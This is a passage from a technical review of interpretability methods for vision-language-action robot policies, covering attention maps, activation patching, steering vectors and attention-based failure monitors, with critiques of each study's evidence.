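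Raw attention from the shallow layers highlights patches that matter. On LIBERO, Evo-1 succeeds 80.5% of the time when a random 30% of each observation is missing, but only 1.2% when the most attended 30% is missing. This is some of the best evidence that attention maps contain information about what a policy needs.

The random control probably exaggerates the gap. Random patches are scattered, so they usually leave parts of every object visible, while a map's highest-ranked patches tend to lie together and can cover a whole object. The random patches also seem to change with each observation, so an object hidden in one may reappear in the next, while a good map keeps hiding the same object. Stricter controls would include random blocks of patches that move with the scene, a map from a different episode, and a mask that always covers the gripper, which is bright in many maps.

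Attention averaged over all layers is a weaker guide to which patches matter. On Meta-World, hiding its top 10% of patches does more harm than hiding random ones, but keeping only its top 10%, 30% or 50% is no better than keeping random patches, and perhaps slightly worse. The results differ because the robot can fail when just one thing the policy needs is hidden, such as the handle of a drawer. When most of the image is hidden, the robot succeeds only if the remaining patches show everything the policy needs, and irrelevant patches with high attention take up some of that limited space.

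Which method does best depends on the benchmark. GRAF-VLA is far ahead on Meta-World until most of the image is hidden. On LIBERO, shallow attention is better when the policy loses 10% of the patches or keeps 30%. Removing the 10% chosen by GRAF-VLA does slightly less damage than removing the 10% chosen by even all-layer attention. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that with two cameras the policy can make up for patches missing from one view. That might shrink the differences between methods, but it doesn't explain why one overtakes another.

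Reversals like this occur with image classifiers too. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared rollout with attention from the final layer. On one dataset, rollout was more faithful, with a deletion score of 0.21 against 0.37 for final-layer attention (lower is better). On another, a random-masking method beat both. Nishankar and colleagues also found that the ranking of explanation methods changed with the network, and that rollout's maps were stable but located objects poorly. A method's success on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another robot.

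### When a larger change in the action matters less

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a single-step test. The robot executed only the actions it planned with every patch visible. At each observation, they also calculated the actions it would have planned with some patches hidden, and the score was the distance between the two action sequences.

By this measure, raw attention does slightly better. On Meta-World, hiding the 40% of patches with the most raw attention shifts the plan by 19.0 on average, compared with 18.1 for GRAF-VLA's top 40%. Hiding everything shifts it by 27.6. Raw attention also does slightly better in most of the insertion results. On LIBERO, its advantage over the whole curve is 4.4% for hiding and 6.9% for insertion. Agrawal and colleagues don't say which version of the baseline they used here, and their tables have no random control.

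So on Meta-World, the patches that shift the plan most are not the ones the robot most needs to succeed. The distance measure weights all changes to the plan equally, although an error matters far more during a grasp than over an empty table. The single-step test also doesn't cover the unfamiliar positions that a robot with a damaged view would drift into.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, found a similar gap with OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks. They divided each episode into phases and replaced one kind of input, such as the wrist image or the instruction, during chosen phases. They based one ranking of these blocks of input on the immediate change in the action, and another on each block's average contribution to success over many complete reruns with different combinations of blocks missing. When they removed the top-ranked blocks and reran the policy, the damage score was 0.81 for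 the ranking based on success, 0.67 for the one based on immediate change and 0.28 for a random ranking.

Their comparison favours the first ranking, which comes from the same kind of experiment as the final test. Another of their results shows more directly that a large and lasting change in movement can leave the outcome intact. When two inputs could partly replace each other, the later one often let the task succeed after the earlier one had gone missing, and in 62.5% of cases it did so without bringing the arm back to its original path.

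The single-step test is still the relevant one for explaining why the arm turned left at a certain moment, but the closed-loop test is more relevant for finding out what the robot needs to finish its job. An attention map that does well on one test may do less well on the other.

### One tuned method and one untuned

GRAF-VLA has four adjustable settings: the preference for deep layers in the language model, the same preference in the decoder, the contrast between heads, and the balance between the two parts of the network. The values Agrawal and colleagues considered allow 1,470 combinations. They selected the settings by closed-loop success under hiding and insertion. The final test uses the same measure and the same tasks, but different random seeds.

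Agrawal and colleagues ran no such search for the raw-attention baseline. They describe its equal weighting of language model and decoder as a published setting, but Luo and colleagues' method has a pruning ratio of 0.5 and no such weight, because its action tokens are inside the language model. A search over layers and weights might have improved raw attention considerably, since its shallow and all-layer versions already differ so much.

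The tuning could account for some of GRAF-VLA's lead on Meta-World. Agrawal and colleagues tuned it there with 30% of the patches hidden or kept, and its largest lead in the insertion test, 25 points over shallow attention, is also at 30%. On LIBERO they tuned it at 50%, where it only ties with shallow attention. They sensibly chose the settings by their effect on the robot rather than by how the maps looked. But the selected settings differ between the benchmarks, and scoring one combination on Meta-World takes 1,000 simulated episodes, which few people could run on a physical robot.

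The comparison also can't show which part of GRAF-VLA helps. Agrawal and colleagues credit the gradient weighting and the cross-attention path with making deep layers useful, but GRAF-VLA also differs from the baseline in how it treats heads and layers and how it balances the language model against the decoder. Running the baseline with a weight of 0.9 for the language model, or GRAF-VLA without gradients, would help to separate these effects. They tested only Evo-1, so it is unknown whether the result holds for a policy such as π0.5, whose action queries also attend to one another.

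### Bright corners and a bright bottle

Some of GRAF-VLA's maps highlight the corners of the image, where there is nothing for the robot to handle. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of vision transformers to store information about the whole image in patches that have little content of their own. In the main text, they write of these patches that the gradient-based score "correctly assigns them importance". In the supplement, they add that hiding such a patch should have little effect on the policy, and that they have not tested their explanation.

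Those two statements are consistent only if we distinguish the token from the patch. The policy may depend on information stored in the corner's token without depending on the corner's pixels. The experimenters hide patches before the encoder processes the image, so the encoder could store that information elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues showed that such storage can move to another patch without loss. But viewers take a heatmap to describe places in the scene, so a bright corner misleads them even if the token matters.

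The corners might also help explain the LIBERO results. If hiding them does nothing, each one uses up part of the 10% that GRAF-VLA can hide. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the corners are dark in a simple Meta-World task in which the robot takes a puck out of a hole, which would fit this explanation. But the corners are bright in another Meta-World task, in which the robot turns a faucet.

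In one LIBERO episode, the bottom-right corner of both camera views brightens strongly only after step 30, which makes a fixed artefact of the kind Larchenko and colleagues found in π0.5 less likely. Agrawal and colleagues think the policy relies more on the whole scene at that stage. If the patches enter the language model row by row under a causal mask, the bottom-right patch is the only one that can attend to all the others in its view, so a summary of the scene could also form there, in the language model rather than the vision encoder. Measuring the length of the patch's token vector as it leaves the encoder, and replacing it there with the same token from another scene, would help show where the summary forms.

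In the same episode, the instruction is to put the bowl on the plate, but at the start the map is brightest over a bottle. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the bottle may influence the planned motion as an obstacle. It might, and a faithful map can highlight things that people don't expect. But the map would look the same if the score were wrong for that frame. In a simulator, the experimenter can remove the bottle and see whether the arm takes a different path.

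## Whether the policy follows its instruction: evidence from internal interventions

Suppose a person tells a robot to put a can of soup in a basket, and the attention map is brightest over the can. The policy may be following the instruction, or it may have learned one movement for this scene that ends at the can whatever the instruction is. The map could look the same in both cases. A masking test could also give the same result, since the arm might depend on seeing the can either way. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to change the instruction or the network's internal activations and see what the robot does.

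### Same scene, different instruction

*Encoded but Not in Control* reports a larger version of the instruction edits that Shi and colleagues tried. The researchers kept each LIBERO-Object scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible, reachable and present in the training data. They recorded which object the robot went for, and repeated the test on real robots.

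| Policy and setting | Went for the object now named (%) | Went for the original object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models. Each scene has six objects, so a robot choosing at random would have gone for the named one about 17% of the time, more often than any of these policies did. This is probably because robot datasets often pair a scene with a single target, so a policy can learn the task without using the object's name. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) likewise found that policies given a new instruction tend to drift towards the object from the training task.

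Linear probes recovered the newly named object from the policies' internal vectors with high accuracy, so the new name did reach the network. Yet attention from the token that named the target could stay on the original object. A heatmap might therefore have revealed the problem under the changed instruction, but it would have looked right under the original one.

### What an attention weight leaves out

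An attention weight doesn't show what a token's value vector contains or how later layers use it. Two policies could produce identical heatmaps, with a weight of 0.4 on the soup can's token, and still choose their actions differently. In the first, the value vector encodes that the can matches the instruction and is 12 cm to the left of the gripper. In the second, it encodes only which familiar scene this is, and later layers turn that into a memorised reach. A probe can show that the instruction is present somewhere in the second network, but not that the action depends on it.

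A researcher can test whether the action depends on a piece of information by replacing an internal vector with one from another run and measuring how the action changes. This can also show roughly where in the network the information affects the action.

### Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied this method to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. The clean input for each step was the original images, robot state and instruction. The corrupted input had the same images and state but a changed instruction, with one of the following:

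- a synonym for a noun or verb
- a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- the opposite direction, such as "right" for "left"
- the name of an object that is not in the scene
- an empty string in place of the whole instruction.

Activation patching then takes three runs. The first uses the clean input and saves the activations. The second uses the corrupted input and measures the error, which here is the squared distance between the policy's predicted denoising movement and the one that leads to the demonstrated action. The third repeats the corrupted run but inserts the saved clean activation at one layer. The effect of layer ℓ is

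error with the clean activation at ℓ − error without it.

For example, if the error is 0.30 with the corrupted instruction and patching layer 3 lowers it to 0.15, layer 3's effect is −0.15. If patching layer 12 leaves the error at 0.30, layer 12's effect is zero.

Activation patching requires a separate run for each layer and position, so Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the error, which gives estimates of the effects at all layers from two forward passes and one backward pass. They then checked selected layers with activation patching.

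In GR00T N1.7, the instruction mattered most in layers 0 to 10 of the 32-layer action module. Reversing a direction had the largest effects, especially in layers 3, 5 and 7. The module can attend to text only in every fourth layer, and the effects rose and fell with its cross-attention layers. The effects appeared across the module's own token sequence, which is separate from the instruction's tokens. The experiment therefore shows which kinds of word mattered, but not how information moved from a particular word to a particular action.

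In π0.5, the estimated effects were concentrated in the first few layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Changing a verb had a slightly larger effect than changing a noun in π0.5, but a smaller one in GR00T. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect in either model. In GR00T, the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym, which fits the finding that policies often reach for the original object regardless of which object the instruction names.

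The approximation was reliable only for GR00T, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with real activation patching. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, and for reversed directions the two methods gave effects of opposite sign, so the layer pattern for π0.5 is much less certain.

The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret. In Wulff and Cangelosi's formula, a negative effect means that the clean activation reduced the error, as expected from a layer that carries the instruction. But they explain negative values in the late layers by saying that the corrupted instruction may have helped. The sizes of the effects are therefore safer to use than their signs.

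Wulff and Cangelosi compared clean and corrupted activations using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities. In GR00T, reversing a direction hardly changed this pattern but had some of the largest effects on the error, so a small change in what the network represents can evidently matter a great deal to later layers.

The study answers a narrower question than the one in its title. Wulff and Cangelosi measured every error against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a policy that correctly turns right gets a high error, and so does one that is confused. They acknowledge that the results show where language influences the action, not whether the policy interprets it correctly. They also used only recorded time steps, so the effects on complete episodes are unknown. They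 could reverse directions only in instructions that mention a direction, so the comparison between types of corruption is partly a comparison between tasks.

### Taking the instruction away

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested complete episodes. In an earlier abstract, Grant and colleagues concluded from more than 25,000 episodes with π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT that "vision completely dominates language" and that policies did as well with an empty prompt as with the correct one. The current version covers five VLAs and ACT in more than 420,000 episodes, and its results are less one-sided.

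| Success rate (%) | π0.5, instruction | π0.5, empty prompt | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 91.0 | 31.6 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 91.0 | 55.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 86.4 | 56.6 | not given | not given |
| LIBERO-Goal | 92.6 | 5.8 | 98.0 | 12.0 |

Both policies nearly always fail on LIBERO-Goal without an instruction, because its ten tasks share one scene. When the scene makes the task clear, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that policies rely on language mainly when the images don't show which task to do.

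π0.5 doesn't fit this neatly, since it loses 59 points on LIBERO-Object, where the scene does identify the task. The choice of corrupted input may explain this. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, π0.5 succeeded at the original LIBERO-Object tasks 96.6% of the time when random nouns replaced the object names, and 64.9% of the time when an unrelated sentence replaced the whole instruction. With the empty prompt in Grant and colleagues' test, the figure is 31.6%. The two teams ran separate evaluations, but the differences are large. The policy seems to need a prompt that resembles its training prompts more than it needs the right noun. A researcher who tried only random nouns would conclude that π0.5 ignores language, and one who tried only the empty prompt would conclude that it depends on language heavily.

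Two smaller tests suggest that the wording of the prompt often has little influence on where the arm goes. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. Swapping the object's name made no statistically significant difference to where the gripper ended up.

Removing the image has a similar problem. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a policy that scored 0.98 for moving in the instructed direction with its usual images. Without an image, its movements became scattered. It may have been taking the direction from a visual cue, or the missing image may have disrupted the policy.

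### Replaying one task's activations in another scene

In one experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded activations from the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert while the robot did task A. Then they gave the policy the scene and instruction for task B, and replaced those layers' activations with the recorded ones at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm's movements resembled task A's more than task B's, and the policy completed task B only 2.6% of the time. They conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

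The test was repeated on a real UR10e arm, with the object from task A moved by 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to the object's recorded position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there.

These results are weaker evidence for fixed coordinates than they appear. Only a final readout follows the last layer, so overwriting that layer almost completely determines the action. Grant and colleagues confirm in an appendix that the output matches the recorded action exactly if the policy also starts from the same random noise. The injection in effect replays the recorded action, and the live image can no longer influence the arm, so even a policy that normally tracked objects perfectly would go to the old position. Random vectors of the same length rarely produced task A's movement, which shows that the content of the recording matters, but this would be true of any policy.

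Without the injection, the same policy reached for the moved object, which is evidence against the idea that it replays fixed coordinates, at least for shifts of this size. LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects away from their usual positions, provides better support for the idea. Grant and colleagues cite results in which moving the objects lowered π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. A memorised movement could explain those failures, but so could a policy that looks for the object and misjudges an unfamiliar reach.

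The results for other policies are mixed. OpenVLA-OFT's movements followed the injected task in 96.4% of cases excluding near-ties and 77.9% including them. For GR00T N1.5, the rate was 57.0% by one measure and 6.7% by another. In ACT, the injection had no effect on the actions, so ACT provides no evidence either way.

### Restoring a goal without an instruction

Grant and colleagues also recorded activations while π0.5 had the correct instruction, then injected them into its vision-language model while the prompt was empty. Success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 6% to 80%. They present this as evidence that vision dominates, but the injection may have worked by restoring the instruction, since Shi and colleagues' knockout results indicate that both the text tokens and the image tokens of π0.5 can carry it.

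Grant and colleagues report a more careful experiment in their appendix that supports that reading. They replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length. They then calculated the average difference between the activations for the true instruction and for the filler, and added it to the filler tokens' activations at a single layer. They used one vector for all of these tokens in π0.5 and a separate vector for each position in the other two models. The table shows how many episodes succeeded at the chosen task in LIBERO-Goal.

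| What the policy received | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler plus the chosen task's difference | 113 of 150 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler plus a random vector of the same length | 6 of 150 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler plus another task's difference | 2 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

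In π0.5 and GR00T, the added vector supplied only the goal, and the policy still had to produce the movement from the live images. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how a policy selects a task than overwriting the last layers is. Adding the vector worked in π0.5 at layers 2 and 5, but a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed, so the network seems to use the instruction in its early layers. A single direction in the vision-language model is usually enough to select the task, which a heatmap could not show.

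The edit had almost no effect in OpenVLA-OFT, although the policy clearly uses the true instruction. OpenVLA-OFT may represent the goal in a different form, so a failed intervention is not evidence that the information is absent.

Each vector came from runs of the same task in the same scene, so it restored a goal that the policy could already carry out, which is narrower than following instructions in general. Grant and colleagues did not test whether a vector could override a competing instruction.

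The results for LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object are compatible. The policies learn to use language in LIBERO-Goal, where they need it, and mostly go for the familiar object in LIBERO-Object, where the scene alone is enough to tell them what to do. Whether a policy follows instructions therefore depends on the task suite, even for a single model.

### When rewording breaks a policy

A policy can also fail when its instruction is reworded without changing the meaning. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) studies VLA-Adapter, in which a vision-language model passes features to a separate action network. VLA-Adapter's success rate on LIBERO-Goal was 98.2% with the usual instructions and 46.8% with reworded ones.

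Yin and Zhang ran the policy on reworded instructions. Just before the last block of the action network, they replaced the language feature with the one from the original wording, and success rose from 60% to 96%. This shows that the changed feature caused most of the failures. Yin and Zhang take it as proof that the correct task information survives the rewording, but the swap can't show that, because the replacement feature brings in information from the original instruction.

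Their next experiment is more convincing on this point. Using eight of the ten tasks, they found 32 directions that separate the features of reworded instructions from those of the originals. They removed these directions from the features of the remaining two tasks, and success, measured over 20 episodes, rose from 55% to 90%. The edit contains no information about which of the two tasks is correct, so the reworded features must still have contained that information. The action network had apparently learned to depend on incidental details of the training phrases.

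### Steering speed and height

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed how a robot moves by editing features they had already identified. The feed-forward network in each transformer layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Each vector makes some words in the vocabulary more likely, so a researcher can label it by the words it boosts most, such as "slow", "slowest" and "calm". Häon and colleagues chose groups of vectors with a common theme and set their weights to a constant while the policy ran.

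The first steering test used OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The second test used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, on a real UR5 arm. The model had learned from demonstrations at several speeds and heights, but its prompts never mentioned these differences. Activating six "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, and activating six "slow" vectors produced the slowest movements. Six random vectors changed little, and adding "low" or "slow" to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering.

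With the opposite edits, the "high" and "fast" vectors, the robot behaved much as it did without any intervention. In the speed test, the robot carried out only its unedited actions, and Häon and colleagues compared the movements that each edited version of the policy would have made, so they did not test whether the robot could finish the task at the slower speed.

The experiments show that these vectors can change a movement, but they don't show that the policy normally uses them to choose its speed. Häon and colleagues make a stronger claim, that VLAs "learn to reason about" their actions from the earliest layers. They found action tokens among the top tokens of vectors in every layer. This is evidence of where action information is present, but neither this finding nor the patching and injection experiments test whether the policy compares options or plans ahead.

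How easily researchers can read and steer such features depends on the policy. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) found that a linear formula could recover action-related features accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA. In π0.5, small linear edits steered the robot while it continued to respond to its surroundings.

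The labels also depend on human judgement. Häon and colleagues' "slow" group included vectors for "safe", their "fast" group included vectors for "risk", and one of the "low" vectors had "high" among its top words. They warn that a group labelled "slow" could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Grant and colleagues had a similar problem with features they extracted automatically and matched to concepts such as "open" or "bowl". Some of these features encoded general movements. Removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information.

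Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks with short, formulaic instructions. On real robots, Grant and colleagues tested injections in one policy on one pair of tasks, and Häon and colleagues tested theirs on two pick-and-place tasks.

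## Attention as a warning signal for robot failure

A person supervising a robot may only need to know whether the current attempt is going wrong, not how the policy chose its actions. An attention map could help with this even if it does not faithfully explain those choices. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical heatmap that looks sensible only when the model is right, which would make it a good warning signal.

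Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an alarm of this kind, called Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring (*OGAM*). It compares a policy's attention during a run with its attention during an earlier successful run, and stops the robot if the two differ for too long. They tested it in LIBERO-Goal on four VLAs, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and UniVLA.

### From patches to roles

OGAM starts from gradient-weighted attention and scales it to add up to 1 over the image. It then uses the outlines of the objects to work out how much attention each one gets. The share of object o at time t is

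sₒ(t) = Σₚ aₚ(t) · cₚₒ(t)

where aₚ(t) is the attention on patch p and cₚₒ(t) is the fraction of that patch the object covers.

In an invented example, the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate" and the image has four patches.

| Patch | Attention | What covers the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | bowl |
| 2 | 0.20 | half plate, half stove |
| 3 | 0.20 | three quarters gripper, one quarter wine bottle |
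| 4 | 0.20 | bare table |

The bowl has a share of 0.40, the plate and the stove 0.10 each, the gripper 0.15 and the wine bottle 0.05. OGAM then sorts these shares into four roles. The objects named in the instruction (the bowl and the plate) get 0.50 together, the strongest competitor (the stove) gets 0.10, the other objects (here only the wine bottle) get 0.05 and the gripper gets 0.15. OGAM does not assign the attention on the table to any role. It then takes the square root of each number so that one large share does not dominate the comparison.

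The roles mean the same thing for every instruction, so the monitor can pool runs of different tasks when it sets its threshold. They also discard a lot of detail, such as whether the policy attends to the rim of the bowl or its base.

### Comparing a run with a successful one

For each task, the monitor stores the four role values over the course of one successful run. It compares new runs with the stored one using dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that stretches one sequence to fit another, because a robot may take longer to reach the bowl and still succeed. One moment in the stored run may match several consecutive moments in the new run, or the reverse, but the order must stay the same. If attention goes from gripper to bowl to plate in both runs, they match well even if one takes twice as long, but stretching can't remove the mismatch if attention in the new run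 also goes to the stove in between.

The monitor calculates two scores from this. The on-track score measures how badly the run so far matches the beginning of the stored run, up to whichever point fits best. The completion score measures how far the run is from completing the stored sequence. A robot that freezes while reaching for the bowl can keep a low on-track score indefinitely, because waiting counts as a slow version of the first phase, but its completion score never falls.

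The monitor subtracts from each score the average for successful runs of the same task at the same moment, and raises an alarm if either difference stays above a threshold for three seconds. It ignores the first two seconds, so the earliest possible stop is at five seconds.

To set the threshold, Darwish and colleagues calculated, for each successful run, the lowest threshold that would have let it finish. They then chose a value that about 95% of these runs do not exceed. OpenVLA had 63 successful runs, so its threshold is the 61st value in ascending order. This method, a form of conformal calibration, needs no examples of failure, which is useful when failures are rare or cause damage.

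### How many failures it stops

All four policies completed the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with the standard instructions. Darwish and colleagues then reworded each instruction in 13 ways without changing its meaning, which gave 130 runs per policy. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped by mistake | Median time of stop in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
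| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

The false-stop rates are less of an achievement than the detection rates, because the threshold is chosen to stop about 5% of successful runs. The threshold was also fitted and tested on the same pool of runs, although each run was scored with a threshold fitted to the others, so Darwish and colleagues claim no guarantee for new episodes. Some of the detection rates are based on few failures. Detecting 11 out of 11, for example, is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The monitor's design also drew on both successful and failed test runs, so it might do somewhat worse on failures in a new set of runs.

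Using the same stopping rule with other signals shows how much each part of OGAM contributes. The figures below are the percentages of failures stopped, with false stops again at 3% to 5%.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Named objects only, with time warping | 66 | 60 | 88 | 100 |
| All roles, without time warping | 69 | 73 | 60 | 100 |
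| Attention share of the named objects | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
| The robot's actions, with time warping | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe on internal activations, trained on failures | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |

Of these signals, the share of attention on the named objects most closely matches how a person checks whether a heatmap is bright on the right object. It is the weakest signal in the table for every policy except π0.5, where it ties with the probe, and it misses 60% of UniVLA's failures. Attention on the target is also low during parts of successful runs, so a low value means little unless the robot's current phase is known.

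The row for actions uses no attention. It tracks the commands the policy sends to the arm, which can be recorded without access to the network's internals. In episode counts, the full monitor stops ten more OpenVLA failures than actions alone, one more OpenVLA-OFT failure, one fewer for UniVLA, and the same number for π0.5. The evidence for using attention over actions therefore comes almost entirely from OpenVLA. Testing the two signals together would show whether attention adds anything to actions for the other three policies.

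### Whether a stop is worth making

A false stop requires a reset and a second attempt, so a monitor with good detection rates can still waste time. On π0.5, OGAM saved 72% of the time spent in 11 failing episodes, or about 158 seconds, but wrongly stopped five runs. It saves time overall only if resetting and repeating each of those runs takes less than about 32 seconds. OpenVLA fails much more often, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 174 seconds per false stop.

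In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) made a fuller version of this calculation on LIBERO-Plus, assuming that a reset uses as many resources as ten typical successful runs. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first moment would do more harm than good if it wrongly stopped more than about 3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT, or about 2% with π0.5. OGAM's false-alarm rates for these policies are above 4%. The limits depend on how often the policy fails and the resources a reset uses. They leave out damage, so a few more unnecessary resets may be acceptable if stopping the robot prevents something like a broken bottle.

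### A clock can predict failure too

In most robot benchmarks, an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. Long episodes are therefore mostly failures, and a monitor can score well simply by raising its alarm late in an episode.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replacing monitors with a clock that receives no data from the camera or the robot. The clock raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than nearly all successful runs. On one simulated pushing task, its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a monitor that uses images and actions. In a controlled test with GR00T N1.7, the clock scored 0.500, no better than chance, when every episode ran for the same time, and 0.965 when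 successful episodes ended at success.

OGAM's test has the same structure, since its failures run to 20 seconds and its successes end earlier. Darwish and colleagues don't include a clock among their baselines. A clock set to stop 5% of the successful runs might well catch most of the failures, though probably later than OGAM does, and the results don't show how much later. For three of the policies, the median stop came at around ten seconds, which is hard to judge without knowing how long their successful runs lasted.

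The π0.5 result is more convincing on this point. The median stop came at five seconds, the earliest the rule allows. A timer set to five seconds would stop every successful run that takes longer than that, whereas OGAM stopped only 4.2% of successful runs. For this policy at least, attention seems to differ between failing and successful runs well before their lengths do. As a general check, Li and colleagues suggest comparing the monitor's outputs at a fixed time, using only the runs still in progress.

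### Right object, missed grasp

OGAM missed 12 of the 118 failures. According to Darwish and colleagues, in most of these cases the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it.

This limits what any attention map can show about success. When a gripper closes a centimetre to the side of a drawer handle, the policy's attention may be almost the same as in a successful grip, because the policy attended to the right object but sent the gripper to the wrong place. Someone viewing the map after the failure would then see nothing wrong. OGAM's role values make such errors harder to detect because they add up all the attention on an object, but a full heatmap would also have trouble showing them, since its patches may be no finer than the error.

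Attention can be unusual when a robot succeeds, as well as normal when it fails. In the false stops that Darwish and colleagues examined, attention moved from the gripper to the target about a second earlier than in the stored run. The monitor counted this as a deviation, although the robot went on to succeed.

### New instructions, old tasks

The reworded instructions describe tasks the policies were trained on. Darwish and colleagues also tested instructions for new tasks, which they made by filling LIBERO-Goal's sentence patterns, such as "put … on …" and "open …", with objects from the scene. This gave 234 candidates. They kept enough to cover every pairing of action and object, action and destination, and object and destination at least once, then removed three that were already in the benchmark, leaving 87.

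A language model labelled 24 of the 87 as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous. People who had not seen the labels agreed on 74. Most of the disagreements were about whether "put X in Y" makes sense when Y is not a container.

None of the four policies completed any of the 24 feasible instructions. The objects, the scene and the verbs were all familiar, and the policies had succeeded on every standard task, so they failed at combining known parts in a new way.

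In 43 of the 87 episodes, including 17 of the 24 feasible ones, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead of the one it was given. If the instruction mentioned the plate, the robot tended to go for the bowl, as in the trained task "put the bowl on the plate". In 13 episodes, the substitution or a clumsy attempt created a hazard that the instruction hadn't called for. The robot tipped over a wine bottle three times, and when told to put the rack in the stove, it turned the stove on and left it on.

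*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar pattern in π0.5. On LIBERO-Goal, altered instructions led the policy to perform other tasks from its training. A readout from the network's representation of the images and prompt identified which task the policy would perform in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 of 45 for a guess based on the wording. The instruction therefore selects among learned behaviours rather than specifying a new one. On LIBERO-Object, when the policy had chosen the wrong object and someone moved that object, the arm still followed it. An attention map could then correctly show the policy tracking an object in detail, even though it was the wrong object.

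OGAM can't monitor these new tasks in its normal way, because no successful run exists for comparison. Darwish and colleagues instead checked whether early attention predicts which object the robot will approach. The most relevant named object had a median share of attention of 0.26 in the 23 episodes where OpenVLA engaged with it, compared with 0.06 in the rest. This is evidence that attention tracks where the arm is going, but it gives no evidence about success, since no run succeeded. They add that the monitor rejects all 87 cases, but a rule that rejected every unfamiliar instruction would do the same.

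### Three attention heads in a navigation model

In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in individual attention heads of NaVILA, one of the navigation models that Makowski and colleagues tested with random masking. NaVILA has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. At each step it receives an instruction and a series of frames from the route so far.

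Jeong and colleagues first looked for heads whose attention moves through the instruction as the robot moves along the route. For the instruction "leave the kitchen, pass the sofa and stop at the door", these heads should attend to "kitchen" in early frames and "door" in late ones. From these they picked the heads whose focus differed most between steps on the correct path and steps after the robot had strayed. Three heads gave the best results on the training routes.

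Their alarm uses entropy, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. The alarm sounds when, for nine steps in a row, entropy stays above 95% of its average over the previous ten steps. They describe a rise in entropy as the warning sign, but steady entropy could also meet this condition, so the alarm may instead detect a lack of moments when attention sharpens. A run must last at least nine steps before the alarm can sound, and longer runs have more chances to trigger it, so an alarm based only on elapsed time would be a useful baseline here as well.

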